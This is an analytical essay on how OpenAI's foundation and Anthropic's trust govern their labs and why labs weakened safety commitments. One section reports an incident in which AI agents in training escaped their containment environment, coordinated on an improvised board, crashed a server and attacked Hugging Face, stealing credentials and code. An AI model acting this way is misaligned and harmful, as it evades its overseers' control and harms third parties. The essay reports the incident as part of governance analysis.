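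Christiano is still about as independent a choice as critics could have expected. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026), he said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Fama and Jensen's theory gave reason to doubt that the foundation would find a director who understands the models well enough to question the managers' account of them, but it now has one. He has only one of eleven votes on the foundation's board, however, and the committee's power depends on what its other members are willing to do.

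### Two delays and one escape

When the restructuring was announced, Public Citizen's Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was illusory because there was "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit". Some evidence emerged in May 2026, when Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the SSC had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information before its final review had caused delays on many other occasions. He added that nobody had pushed back.

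This is the best evidence so far that a foundation can hold up a frontier lab's releases. The case for foundation ownership predicts this behaviour, and none of the older foundations in the earlier histories showed it. How much it proves depends on the length of the delays, which Kolter's published remarks don't give. If a new model would add 10% to OpenAI's revenue of $10 billion a quarter, delaying it would cost about $77 million for a week and about $2 billion for six months. Managers who accept a week's delay without complaint might fight hard against a six-month one.

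The Hugging Face incident tested the oversight of models that OpenAI had not released. In the spring of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training got onto the internet from an environment meant to contain them. From May they exchanged messages on an improvised board. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to one of its evaluations but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later.

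About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They stole credentials and copied private code, carrying out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI realised about a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack, that its own models were responsible.

The harm came before any release, so a power to halt releases could not have prevented it. The SSC's authority also covers how the company develops models, but a committee of part-time directors can only stop an experiment if somebody tells them it is going wrong. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs in May and June.

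OpenAI said publicly that the SSC would oversee its investigation. In August the company paused a significant part of its work on its next model, Astra, until it could meet a higher security standard, and it promised to revise its safety framework. The pause showed real caution and was probably expensive. It is unclear whether the foundation demanded the pause or the managers chose it, so it is weak evidence about the value of the foundation's control.

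Not For Private Gain found no sign that the foundation had hired anyone to help the committee, although it had recruited people to run its grant programmes. The California agreement lets the foundation insist on the staff it reasonably needs, so its directors could fix any shortage of help for the committee themselves.

### How critics grade the first year

The *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published a year after the agreements, concludes that OpenAI met "the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". It points to a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, signed about two months after the restructuring. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares in Cerebras. Such a conflict would worry any company's shareholders, but it matters more here because the foundation's directors are supposed to be disinterested.

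The report card also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission and dissolving four safety teams over about two years. The first charge is weaker than it sounds because OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from a description of its mission, not from its legal purpose. Not For Private Gain quoted that purpose before the restructuring as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and the California agreement keeps it unchanged in the nonprofit's certificate. The loss of the teams is more serious because the SSC depends on the company's own safety staff to find problems.

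Not For Private Gain assessed the agreements clause by clause and reached a more mixed verdict. It judged OpenAI compliant on the foundation's Class N shares and the SSC's power to stop releases. It called OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the requirements to consider only the mission in safety decisions and to give the foundation enough resources. For many other clauses, it could only presume compliance because the relevant documents and meetings are private. Both sets of critics had opposed the restructuring, so their concessions are probably more reliable than their complaints.

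OpenAI says its structure is the industry's strongest example of mission-focused governance. After the Hugging Face incident, it disclosed several other safety incidents, and it asked California's governor to strengthen the state's AI safety law with independent audits and shutdown controls. The critics reply that OpenAI's own reforms are still voluntary.

The attorneys general have more power than the campaigners to investigate. Bonta's office has said it is investigating the Hugging Face incident. If the foundation's directors ignored a danger for commercial reasons, he could argue they had broken both the 2025 agreement and their duty to the charity. Such a case would give a court its first chance to decide what "safety and security" means.

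### Musk's lawsuit and the planned share listing

Musk gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars in its early years and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued Altman and OpenAI, arguing that they had betrayed the charitable purpose for which he had donated. The case, *Musk v. Altman*, went to trial in federal court in California in spring 2026.

The lawsuit did not undo the restructuring. In September, four months after Kolter's testimony, the foundation still held its Class N shares and OpenAI was still preparing to sell shares to the public. The trial mattered to the question of control mainly because it put the SSC's two delays on the record and revealed details of the directors' outside investments that no regulator had made public. Musk was an awkward person to defend the charity's interests, since he owned a competing lab and stood to gain from anything that slowed OpenAI down. But few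 other private people would have had the legal standing or the money to bring the case.

OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a share listing in June 2026 (Scripps News, *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company*, 2026). Within days, 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company over user safety, data practices and child protection, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). In August, OpenAI's chief financial officer told employees that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner, and in September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026.

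Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy, who belong to a coalition of more than 50 organisations critical of the restructuring, have asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to pause the listing or attach conditions to it. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026), they warn investors that the foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board.

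The risk to investors that they describe is a strength in a mission lock. A listing would dilute the foundation's 26% stake, but it would not affect the Class N shares unless the foundation agreed. With thousands of new shareholders, it would also be harder to assemble the very large majority needed to remove a director. The danger is that banks and large investors can ask for changes to the foundation's rights during negotiations before the listing. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that those rights, and the SSC's contract with the company, will survive the listing.

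### A guardian with $167 billion at stake

The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with about $167 billion, which makes it the largest charity in the United States by assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the tax filing that revealed the year-end figure. That figure consists of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The shares are probably worth more now. If all of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March 2026 paid for new shares, the foundation's stake fell to about 22%, worth roughly $190 billion.

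The OpenAI Foundation has given away very little of its wealth so far. It granted about $41 million in 2025, although it received its large stake in OpenAI only in the last ten weeks of that year. It has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but has set no timetable. In March 2026, it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year.

Because of these sums, Eldar and Ørberg think the restructuring moved OpenAI towards the income-generating model, in which a nonprofit controls a company to fund charitable work elsewhere. Taylor's description of the new arrangement fits that model well. He said that the more the company succeeds, the more the foundation's stake is worth and the more the foundation can give. When a lawyer at the Musk trial asked whether the nonprofit employed people for AI safety research, Taylor called it a "grantmaking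 organization" and said that the company "ensures safety".

But the agreements include a committee that can stop a profitable product and a rule that forbids directors to consider profit. A foundation that existed only to raise money would have no use for either. OpenAI is better described as a hybrid, with a socially oriented company's rules for safety decisions and an income-generating company's incentives for nearly everything else. Eldar and Ørberg are right that it has moved toward the income-generating model, since the mission used to come first in every decision.

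The hybrid makes one board responsible for both safety and grants, and the two can conflict. With its 22% stake, the foundation would bear about $1.1 billion of the cost of a $5 billion delay, more than the minimum it planned to spend in its first full year. Its directors would be choosing between a small reduction in a risk that nobody can measure well and grants that could pay for medical research. The law requires them to ignore the money when they decide about safety, but they would still know how much the foundation stood to lose.

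The foundation's warrant, its right to further shares, makes the incentive worse. The warrant pays out only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Suppose a careful plan would certainly multiply the price by nine, while a reckless one has an equal chance of multiplying it by sixteen or by two. Both average nine, so the foundation's ordinary shares give it no reason to prefer either plan, but the warrant can pay out only under the reckless one. Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that the warrant could bias the SSC's decisions about releases, because the committee's members sit on the board that would receive the extra shares on the foundation's behalf.

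## Anthropic's trust: control without ownership

The OpenAI Foundation's directors judge the safety of models that could add billions of dollars to the foundation's wealth. Anthropic tried to avoid this conflict by letting people who own none of the company choose most of its directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds a single share that lets it elect them. The share pays no dividends and the trustees cannot sell it, so the trust would lose no money if Anthropic delayed a model by six months.

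Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company created the trust's share at the end of a funding round in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors who would balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit at "key junctures", when its decisions would affect people far beyond Anthropic. The trustees are supposed to do the same. OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when they decide about safety, so their duty is stricter on paper. In the earlier example of a $5 billion delay, a trustee could decide how much weight to give the shareholders' $4 billion loss and the public's gain.

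Because the LTBT has no valuable stake in Anthropic, it avoids some of the problems that older foundations had. Wellcome's trustees sold their company because the money could do more good elsewhere, but the LTBT has nothing valuable to sell. Its right to choose directors also doesn't depend on how much of the company it owns, so it can't lose that right by not buying new shares, which is how the Krupp Foundation lost its veto. However, the trust's share brings in no income, so its trustees would need someone else's money to hire experts who could check Anthropic's safety tests, whereas the Novo Nordisk Foundation can pay for its own advisers out of dividends.

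### Five kinds of share

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Elects a majority of the directors, with a restriction on one seat | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
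| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |
| A | The public, the founders and other shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |

The founders' Class F share is newer than the trust. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that, before the listing, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve it. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together the founders own a little under a tenth of the company, but Class F gives them a majority of the general vote, no matter how many new shares Anthropic issues.

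The general vote fills the three board seats that the trust doesn't. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), explains that before the listing, outside investors holding preferred shares elected one of these directors, Yasmin Razavi, on their own. Now the founders can outvote everyone else for all three seats. The prospectus warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

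An impatient investor therefore can't vote in a board that is more willing to release a model. Anthropic's lock is about as strong as possible on this point, though the founders' share now provides much of the protection that the trust was meant to provide.

Investors have become used to founders who keep control. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while shares in those with one class have trailed slightly. Founder control may not be the reason for the difference, since founders of the most promising companies are best placed to demand it.

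### Three directors or four

Most accounts say the trust chooses four of the seven directors. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the trust elects only three by itself. It nominates a fourth, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

Suppose a model does badly in its safety tests, the founders want to release it anyway, and the trustees want to hold it back. The trustees can't order a delay. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus denies them any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They can urge the directors to stop the release and can replace three of the directors. If those three vote to hold the model back and the founders' three vote to release it, the remaining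 director decides. The trustees can't replace that director unless the nominating committee agrees.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sits on the committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to do the committee's job, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". The trust's formal control has therefore allowed an executive to join the committee that limits that control.

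The same rules work much better if the founders want to hold a model back and investors want it released, because investors can't remove any director without the founders' votes or the trust's. The arrangement protects cautious managers from shareholders, but it gives the trustees much less power over managers who aren't cautious.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told Ortutay that trustees who disagree with the directors "will have to go through the effort of removing directors" and may be unable to remove a majority. Replacing even three directors would take time and would be a drastic response to a dispute over one model.

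The 2023 design gave the trustees advance notice of certain major board decisions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Loops gives two examples, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article published four days before the prospectus, describes a stronger trust that can block important decisions. Before the listing, Anthropic needed the trust's consent to turn the Class T share into ordinary shares, but that veto covered only changes to the trust's own share and was much narrower than a veto over releases.

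### Who can overrule the trustees

The trust's 2023 design included what Anthropic called a failsafe, which allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic planned to raise the required majority as the trust gained power over the board.

The company had a reasonable case for this. Nobody had tried such a trust at an AI lab, and trustees who choose their own successors could become careless or pursue their own aims, as Fama and Jensen's theory suggests. But whoever can remove bad trustees can also remove good ones who have just delayed a profitable model.

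*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, objected that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The complaint was fair, because the protection depends almost entirely on the size of the majority and on whose votes count towards it.

Before November 2025, one of the thresholds for rewriting the trust was 75% of the voting power, under certain conditions, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* on Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses AI to check its entries. A 75% threshold offers less protection than it seems to when a few groups hold most of the votes. If investors held 60% and the founders 20%, the two groups could together rewrite the trust even if the trustees and everyone else objected.

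Secrecy made the trust harder to assess for three years. On 7 October 2026, loops pointed out that the trust agreement was still private. The trust also appeared to have joined a separate voting agreement, also private, that might have restricted its choice of directors.

The listing gave the founders a larger part in any attempt to overrule the trustees. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that changing the structure requires substantial agreement from several groups. Employees have a say because their Class E shares carry votes on specified protections. Investors can't win any vote in which the Class F share counts unless the founders support them.

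In November 2023, OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave to overturn their board's decision. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's staff and founders could defeat the trustees with a vote. Employees who own shares would have a financial reason to do so if the trustees were delaying an important product. But many of them joined Anthropic because of its safety mission, so a founder who wanted to scrap the trust purely for profit might fail to persuade them.

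The case for giving the founders so much power is that they are committed to the mission. The prospectus calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to KSL. *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (NPR, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, before ringing Nasdaq's opening bell, said an "obsession with safety" had been part of Anthropic from the start. If he is right, the founders may protect safety better than trustees who know less about AI. Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model is some evidence for this. But a mission lock is supposed to work even if the people in charge change their minds, and the trust offers limited protection against that.

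### When the founders leave

Class F disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days, which would require five to leave. All seven were members when Anthropic listed, so their control could easily outlast the next decade, which may be the most dangerous period for AI.

Investors could gain some influence earlier if the founders fell out. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose one founder has left, the other six are split three to three over a new director, and the Class A shares vote 60% to 40% in favour. The Class F votes then split the same way, so the Class A shareholders decide the election.

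Once Class F is gone, ordinary shareholders will choose the three directors whom the founders choose now. KSL reports that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. A hostile investor would need more than one annual election to replace most of the board, and the trust would still have its own seats because Class T has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. But if the rule about the nominating committee's consent still applies, the trust's majority will depend on who controls that committee.

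Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the trust's share, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if Class T passed to somebody with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the company's public-benefit provisions. Those provisions only require them to balance profit with other interests, so they would be a poor substitute for trustees who cared about safety.

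### The trustees and the directors they chose

Anthropic's founders helped select the first five trustees in 2023, including Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The trustees have since chosen their successors by majority vote, after notifying the nominating committee. According to Zinner, trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit.

Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust and is the only original trustee still in office. Another trustee, Richard Fontaine, leads the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, joined in June 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. The fifth seat was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

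Anthropic lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise, but none of these four made a career in it. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. This is a weakness, because somebody has to recognise when a company's account of its safety tests is incomplete. But Bernanke has made unpopular decisions during a crisis, and Stubbs advises the US government on technical questions of national security. They may be better prepared than most AI researchers to resist pressure, if somebody tells them what is wrong.

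Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview with Stokel-Walker. He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Both effects are plausible. Founders who care about safety will probably pick trustees who share that concern, but those trustees may find it hard to believe that the founders are making a dangerous mistake.

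The trust's director appointments are the easiest part of its record to check. Under the 2023 plan, it would elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. It appointed the software executive Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, followed in early 2026, after the board grew to seven seats.

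Narasimhan's appointment on 14 April 2026 gave the trust's directors four of the seven seats. Kreps, one of the four, left in May, so their majority lasted only weeks. His seat was still empty on 7 October, which left them with three of the six occupied seats for more than four months. As loops notes, the chief executive could generally break a tie, so Dario Amodei would have had the final say if the board had split evenly over a release in that time.

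The trustees may have left the board seat empty for months simply because they wanted to find the right person. But filling board seats is their main power, and by leaving this one empty they gave up the majority that the trust exists to provide. A controlling shareholder would be unlikely to leave its own board seat empty for so long while the company prepared for one of the largest listings in history.

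### Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation

Anthropic's arrangement is stronger on two of the four points below, and OpenAI's is stronger on the other two.

| | Anthropic's LTBT | OpenAI Foundation | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller's money at stake | None | About 22% of the company, plus a warrant | Anthropic |
| Overlap with management | Trustees are separate from the company's board | Nine of eleven directors also sit on the company's board | Anthropic |
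| Express power over releases | None; the trust acts through directors | A committee can halt a release | OpenAI |
| Outside enforcer | The company and some long-standing shareholders | Two state attorneys general | OpenAI |

Anthropic keeps much of its charitable money separate from the trust, in a Public Benefit Fund, which holds about 847 million Class N shares worth some $70 billion at the listing price. This separation is an advantage, though it would weaken if the trustees came to depend on the fund for grants they wanted to make.

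Anthropic's founders, who share control with the trust, do have money at stake. Each founder's Class A shares were worth about $20 billion at the listing price. In the earlier example, a delay that was good for the public cost shareholders 0.4% of the lab's value. A similar loss would cost each founder about $80 million, or closer to $16 million given their pledge to give away 80% of their wealth. That is unlikely to worry a billionaire much, but a delay that halved the share price would be much harder to accept.

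Anthropic's trustees are also more independent of the people they oversee. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" when a foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. But this separation may leave Anthropic's trustees with less information than the OpenAI Foundation, which can demand staff and research from the company.

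OpenAI has the clearer rule on releases. Its internal framework leaves the first decision to Altman or somebody he designates, but the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release and has already asked for two delays. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of two trust appointees, Narasimhan and Liddell. Anthropic's directors could presumably stop a release under their general authority over the company. But when Stokel-Walker asked who has the final say over a dangerous model, Frazier said he had not seen an explicit mandate for management to defer to the board.

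An explicit power matters because it allows small interventions. OpenAI's committee can ask for three more weeks of testing without dismissing anyone. Anthropic's trustees can make the same request, but if the directors refuse, the trustees' only formal response is to replace them. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita discussed what would make safety precautions last when they conflict sharply with profit. A power that is easy to use probably has a better chance of making them last than one that the trustees would save for an emergency.

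OpenAI also has stronger outside enforcers in the two attorneys general. Anthropic's trust agreement could be enforced by the company and by groups of shareholders who had held enough of its equity for long enough, according to a passage quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. The trust may need to resist these same parties. If the trustees neglected safety and the share price rose, few shareholders would have a financial reason to complain.

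Anthropic's listing partly makes up for this. The company must now publish regular accounts and disclose serious risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Gadinis told Ortutay that the pressure to be open with investors could be as powerful as the trust. But investors who sue over a hidden safety problem will be trying to recover money they lost on their shares, and winning that money won't prevent the model's release.

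## Who pushes AI labs to drop safety commitments?

Foundation ownership mainly protects a lab from its investors, so it helps much less against pressure from elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all weakened published commitments since the start of 2025. The most likely cause was competition at OpenAI and Anthropic, and governments' demand for military AI at Google. There is no public evidence that an investor asked for any of the three changes, though an investor who asked would have had good reason to keep it quiet.

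These causes are hard to separate because one can work through another. An investor may press for a release only because a rival is about to launch, and managers may weaken a policy before anyone asks because they expect to raise money soon.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

In December 2023, OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, a policy for handling models that could cause severe harm. OpenAI promised to deploy only models it rated "medium" risk or lower after adding safeguards. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

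OpenAI replaced that policy in April 2025 with a second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under it, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another lab releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. When it announced the change, OpenAI said it would do so only if it first confirmed that the risks had really changed, told the public about the adjustment, judged that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its own safeguards stronger than the other lab's.

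The conditions are real limits, but the comparison with the other lab sets a low standard. If every lab had such a clause, each could weaken its commitments until it was only slightly more careful than the least careful lab.

OpenAI presented the clause on rivals as a response to changes among frontier developers, but critics saw a wider retreat on safety. The Decoder noted that the new framework came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said at the time that the company was quietly reducing its commitments. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause itself also drew criticism.

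Competition is the most likely explanation, since only a rival's release can trigger the clause. DeepSeek had released a strong reasoning model three months earlier. Investors also had influence, because SoftBank had just agreed to a large conditional investment. But an investor who wanted faster releases would have gained little from an exception that OpenAI has to announce and can use only after a competitor behaves badly. The evidence, which is the clause's wording and timing, is moderate.

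A foundation owner would probably not have prevented the change, because OpenAI's nonprofit already controlled the company in April 2025 and the Safety and Security Committee existed. Either the nonprofit's directors agreed with the clause or they failed to stop it.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had been the best-known safety commitment in the industry. The first version, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, which set stricter safeguards for more dangerous abilities. PC Gamer quotes the policy's requirement to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fell behind. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the promise covered development and deployment.

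Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third version, ended that promise when it took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do whatever happens from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that can compress two years of AI progress into one. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if all its competitors can show that they have contained the risk and Anthropic can't yet match them.

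Suppose Anthropic builds such a model and cannot show that it is safe. The new policy requires a delay if Anthropic's nearest rival is a year behind, but if a careless rival is two months behind, Anthropic may continue as long as it explains its reasoning. The old policy would have required a pause in both cases.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Passing quick biology tests, for example, no longer proved a model safe or dangerous, and more powerful models were available by the time a slower laboratory study had finished. Second, the American government had turned away from safety rules and towards competitiveness. Third, some of the strictest safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND had called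 that level of security "currently not possible".

Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor quoted an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outside observers thought Anthropic had simply broken its word. Some now expected it to make only those safety efforts that would not interfere much with its business. On this view, competition was partly an excuse. The policy gives the critics some support. In it, Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which a careful lab pauses while reckless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen", so it was giving up the promise before keeping it had seriously hurt the company.

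Anthropic can reply that changing a policy openly in advance is better than breaking it in an emergency. That is a fair defence of the timing, but it means managers acted on a forecast about their rivals. People who own shares in a lab may find such forecasts easy to believe.

The evidence about investors is indirect. Amodei has said in an interview that proposing even slight restraint puts trillions of dollars of capital against him. Anthropic was also widely expected to go public, but it had recently raised $30 billion, so it was under less pressure than a lab with nine months of cash. Competition remains the most likely cause, though the evidence is moderate. Anthropic named it repeatedly and still promises to delay if it has a clear lead.

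Under the policy's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The trustees could advise against the change but could not block it, and the directors they had chosen were not yet a majority of the board.

A foundation with full control could have insisted on keeping the old promise until a reckless rival appeared. But it might well have accepted Anthropic's argument, since even an owner faithful to its mission has little reason to wait if rivals would create most of the risk that waiting avoids.

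The new policy did give the trustees the power to reject a risk report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other labs create anyway. In that case, both the board and the LTBT must approve the report. This is a useful check on the argument most likely to excuse a dangerous release. However, the board could later remove this requirement by consulting the trustees, without needing their approval. Anthropic says it had already issued three further versions of the policy by the end of May.

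### Google drops its ban on weapons

Google's clearest retreat was from its limits on how customers could use its technology. In 2018, thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms.

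Google deleted the list in February 2025. In its new principles, it promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, cited global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on national security. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that Google would probably now work on technology that could kill people directly.

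Outside investors could not have forced this change. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, so other shareholders could not have replaced the board for refusing to build weapons. But the founders are also very large shareholders and share other investors' interest in profit.

The pressure on Google to drop safety commitments most likely came from governments, as customers rather than regulators. Military contracts were growing, and its cloud competitors were already selling to armed forces. The evidence for this is weak because it depends mostly on Google's explanation and on who stood to gain.

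A foundation might have made the most difference in this case. If one had controlled Google DeepMind under a charter that banned weapons work, managers would have needed its board, and perhaps a regulator, to agree to remove the ban, instead of just updating a web page. A charter that only told the lab to benefit humanity would have been much less useful. Hassabis, one of the DeepMind founders who had sought legal independence from Google, helped write the case for dropping Google's ban.

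### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic faced a similar question a year later and refused to loosen its usage policy, which did not allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. It had signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in summer 2025, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use and set a deadline of 27 February 2026.

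A day before the deadline, Amodei replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*). President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months, and the Pentagon moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth claimed that government contractors would then have to stop using Anthropic's technology in all their business, but Anthropic disputed that he had the power to require this.

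The lost contract mattered much less than the designation. Anthropic's annual revenue was then running at about $19 billion, about 80% of it from businesses. If a tenth of those sales had disappeared because customers feared trouble with the government, Anthropic would have lost about $1.5 billion a year, more than seven times the contract's maximum value.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best public evidence of investors pressing the company over one of its limits. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) describes contacts between Anthropic's executives and large backers, including Amazon and the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq. The investors wanted a settlement that would avoid a ban, and some complained that Amodei had antagonised officials. *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) reports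 that Amazon's chief executive declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up in a meeting with Hegseth. *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) found that the company's best-known backers stayed silent in public.

But the six Anthropic investors Mathews interviewed disagreed about the company's position. One said he "did not agree" with it, while others supported it, and one thought Anthropic had done the right thing even if it lost money. Six is a small sample of roughly 270 investors, and the largest ones have the most influence. Still, the interviews are evidence that investors don't always want a lab to drop its limits.

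The timing also makes it unlikely that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in order to please the Pentagon. The new Responsible Scaling Policy took effect three days before the deadline, in the same week the company refused the government's demand.

No form of ownership could have prevented this pressure from the government. A foundation can refuse to sell its shares or replace the directors, but the government can still cancel contracts and scare away customers. A foundation could at most give managers time to hold out, provided the lab can afford the lost revenue.

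A foundation might even make a lab look less reliable to the government. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in October. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Officials could make the same argument about a foundation whose charter required it to restrict what a lab's models do.

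### What staff stand to lose

Employees who own shares can gain as much from a release as investors do. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* called them "superstakeholders" for this reason. When Altman's firing in November 2023 threatened OpenAI's planned share sale, its staff had a financial reason to want him back.

The sums have grown since then. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation, according to press reports. In spring 2025, when Anthropic was valued at $61.5 billion, it reportedly offered to buy up to $2 million of shares from each eligible employee. An employee who kept $2 million of shares instead of selling them would have had about $49 million at the November 2026 IPO price if Anthropic had issued no new shares in the meantime, or about $39 million if new shares had diluted her stake by a fifth.

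An ordinary delay threatens little of this wealth. At the 0.4% loss in the earlier example, an employee with $5 million of shares would lose $20,000, which many people who joined a lab for its mission would probably accept. A crisis that cancels a share sale is much worse, because she might have no other way to sell her shares. Staff pressure is therefore likely to be strongest just before a sale or a listing, and against decisions that threaten the company's whole valuation.

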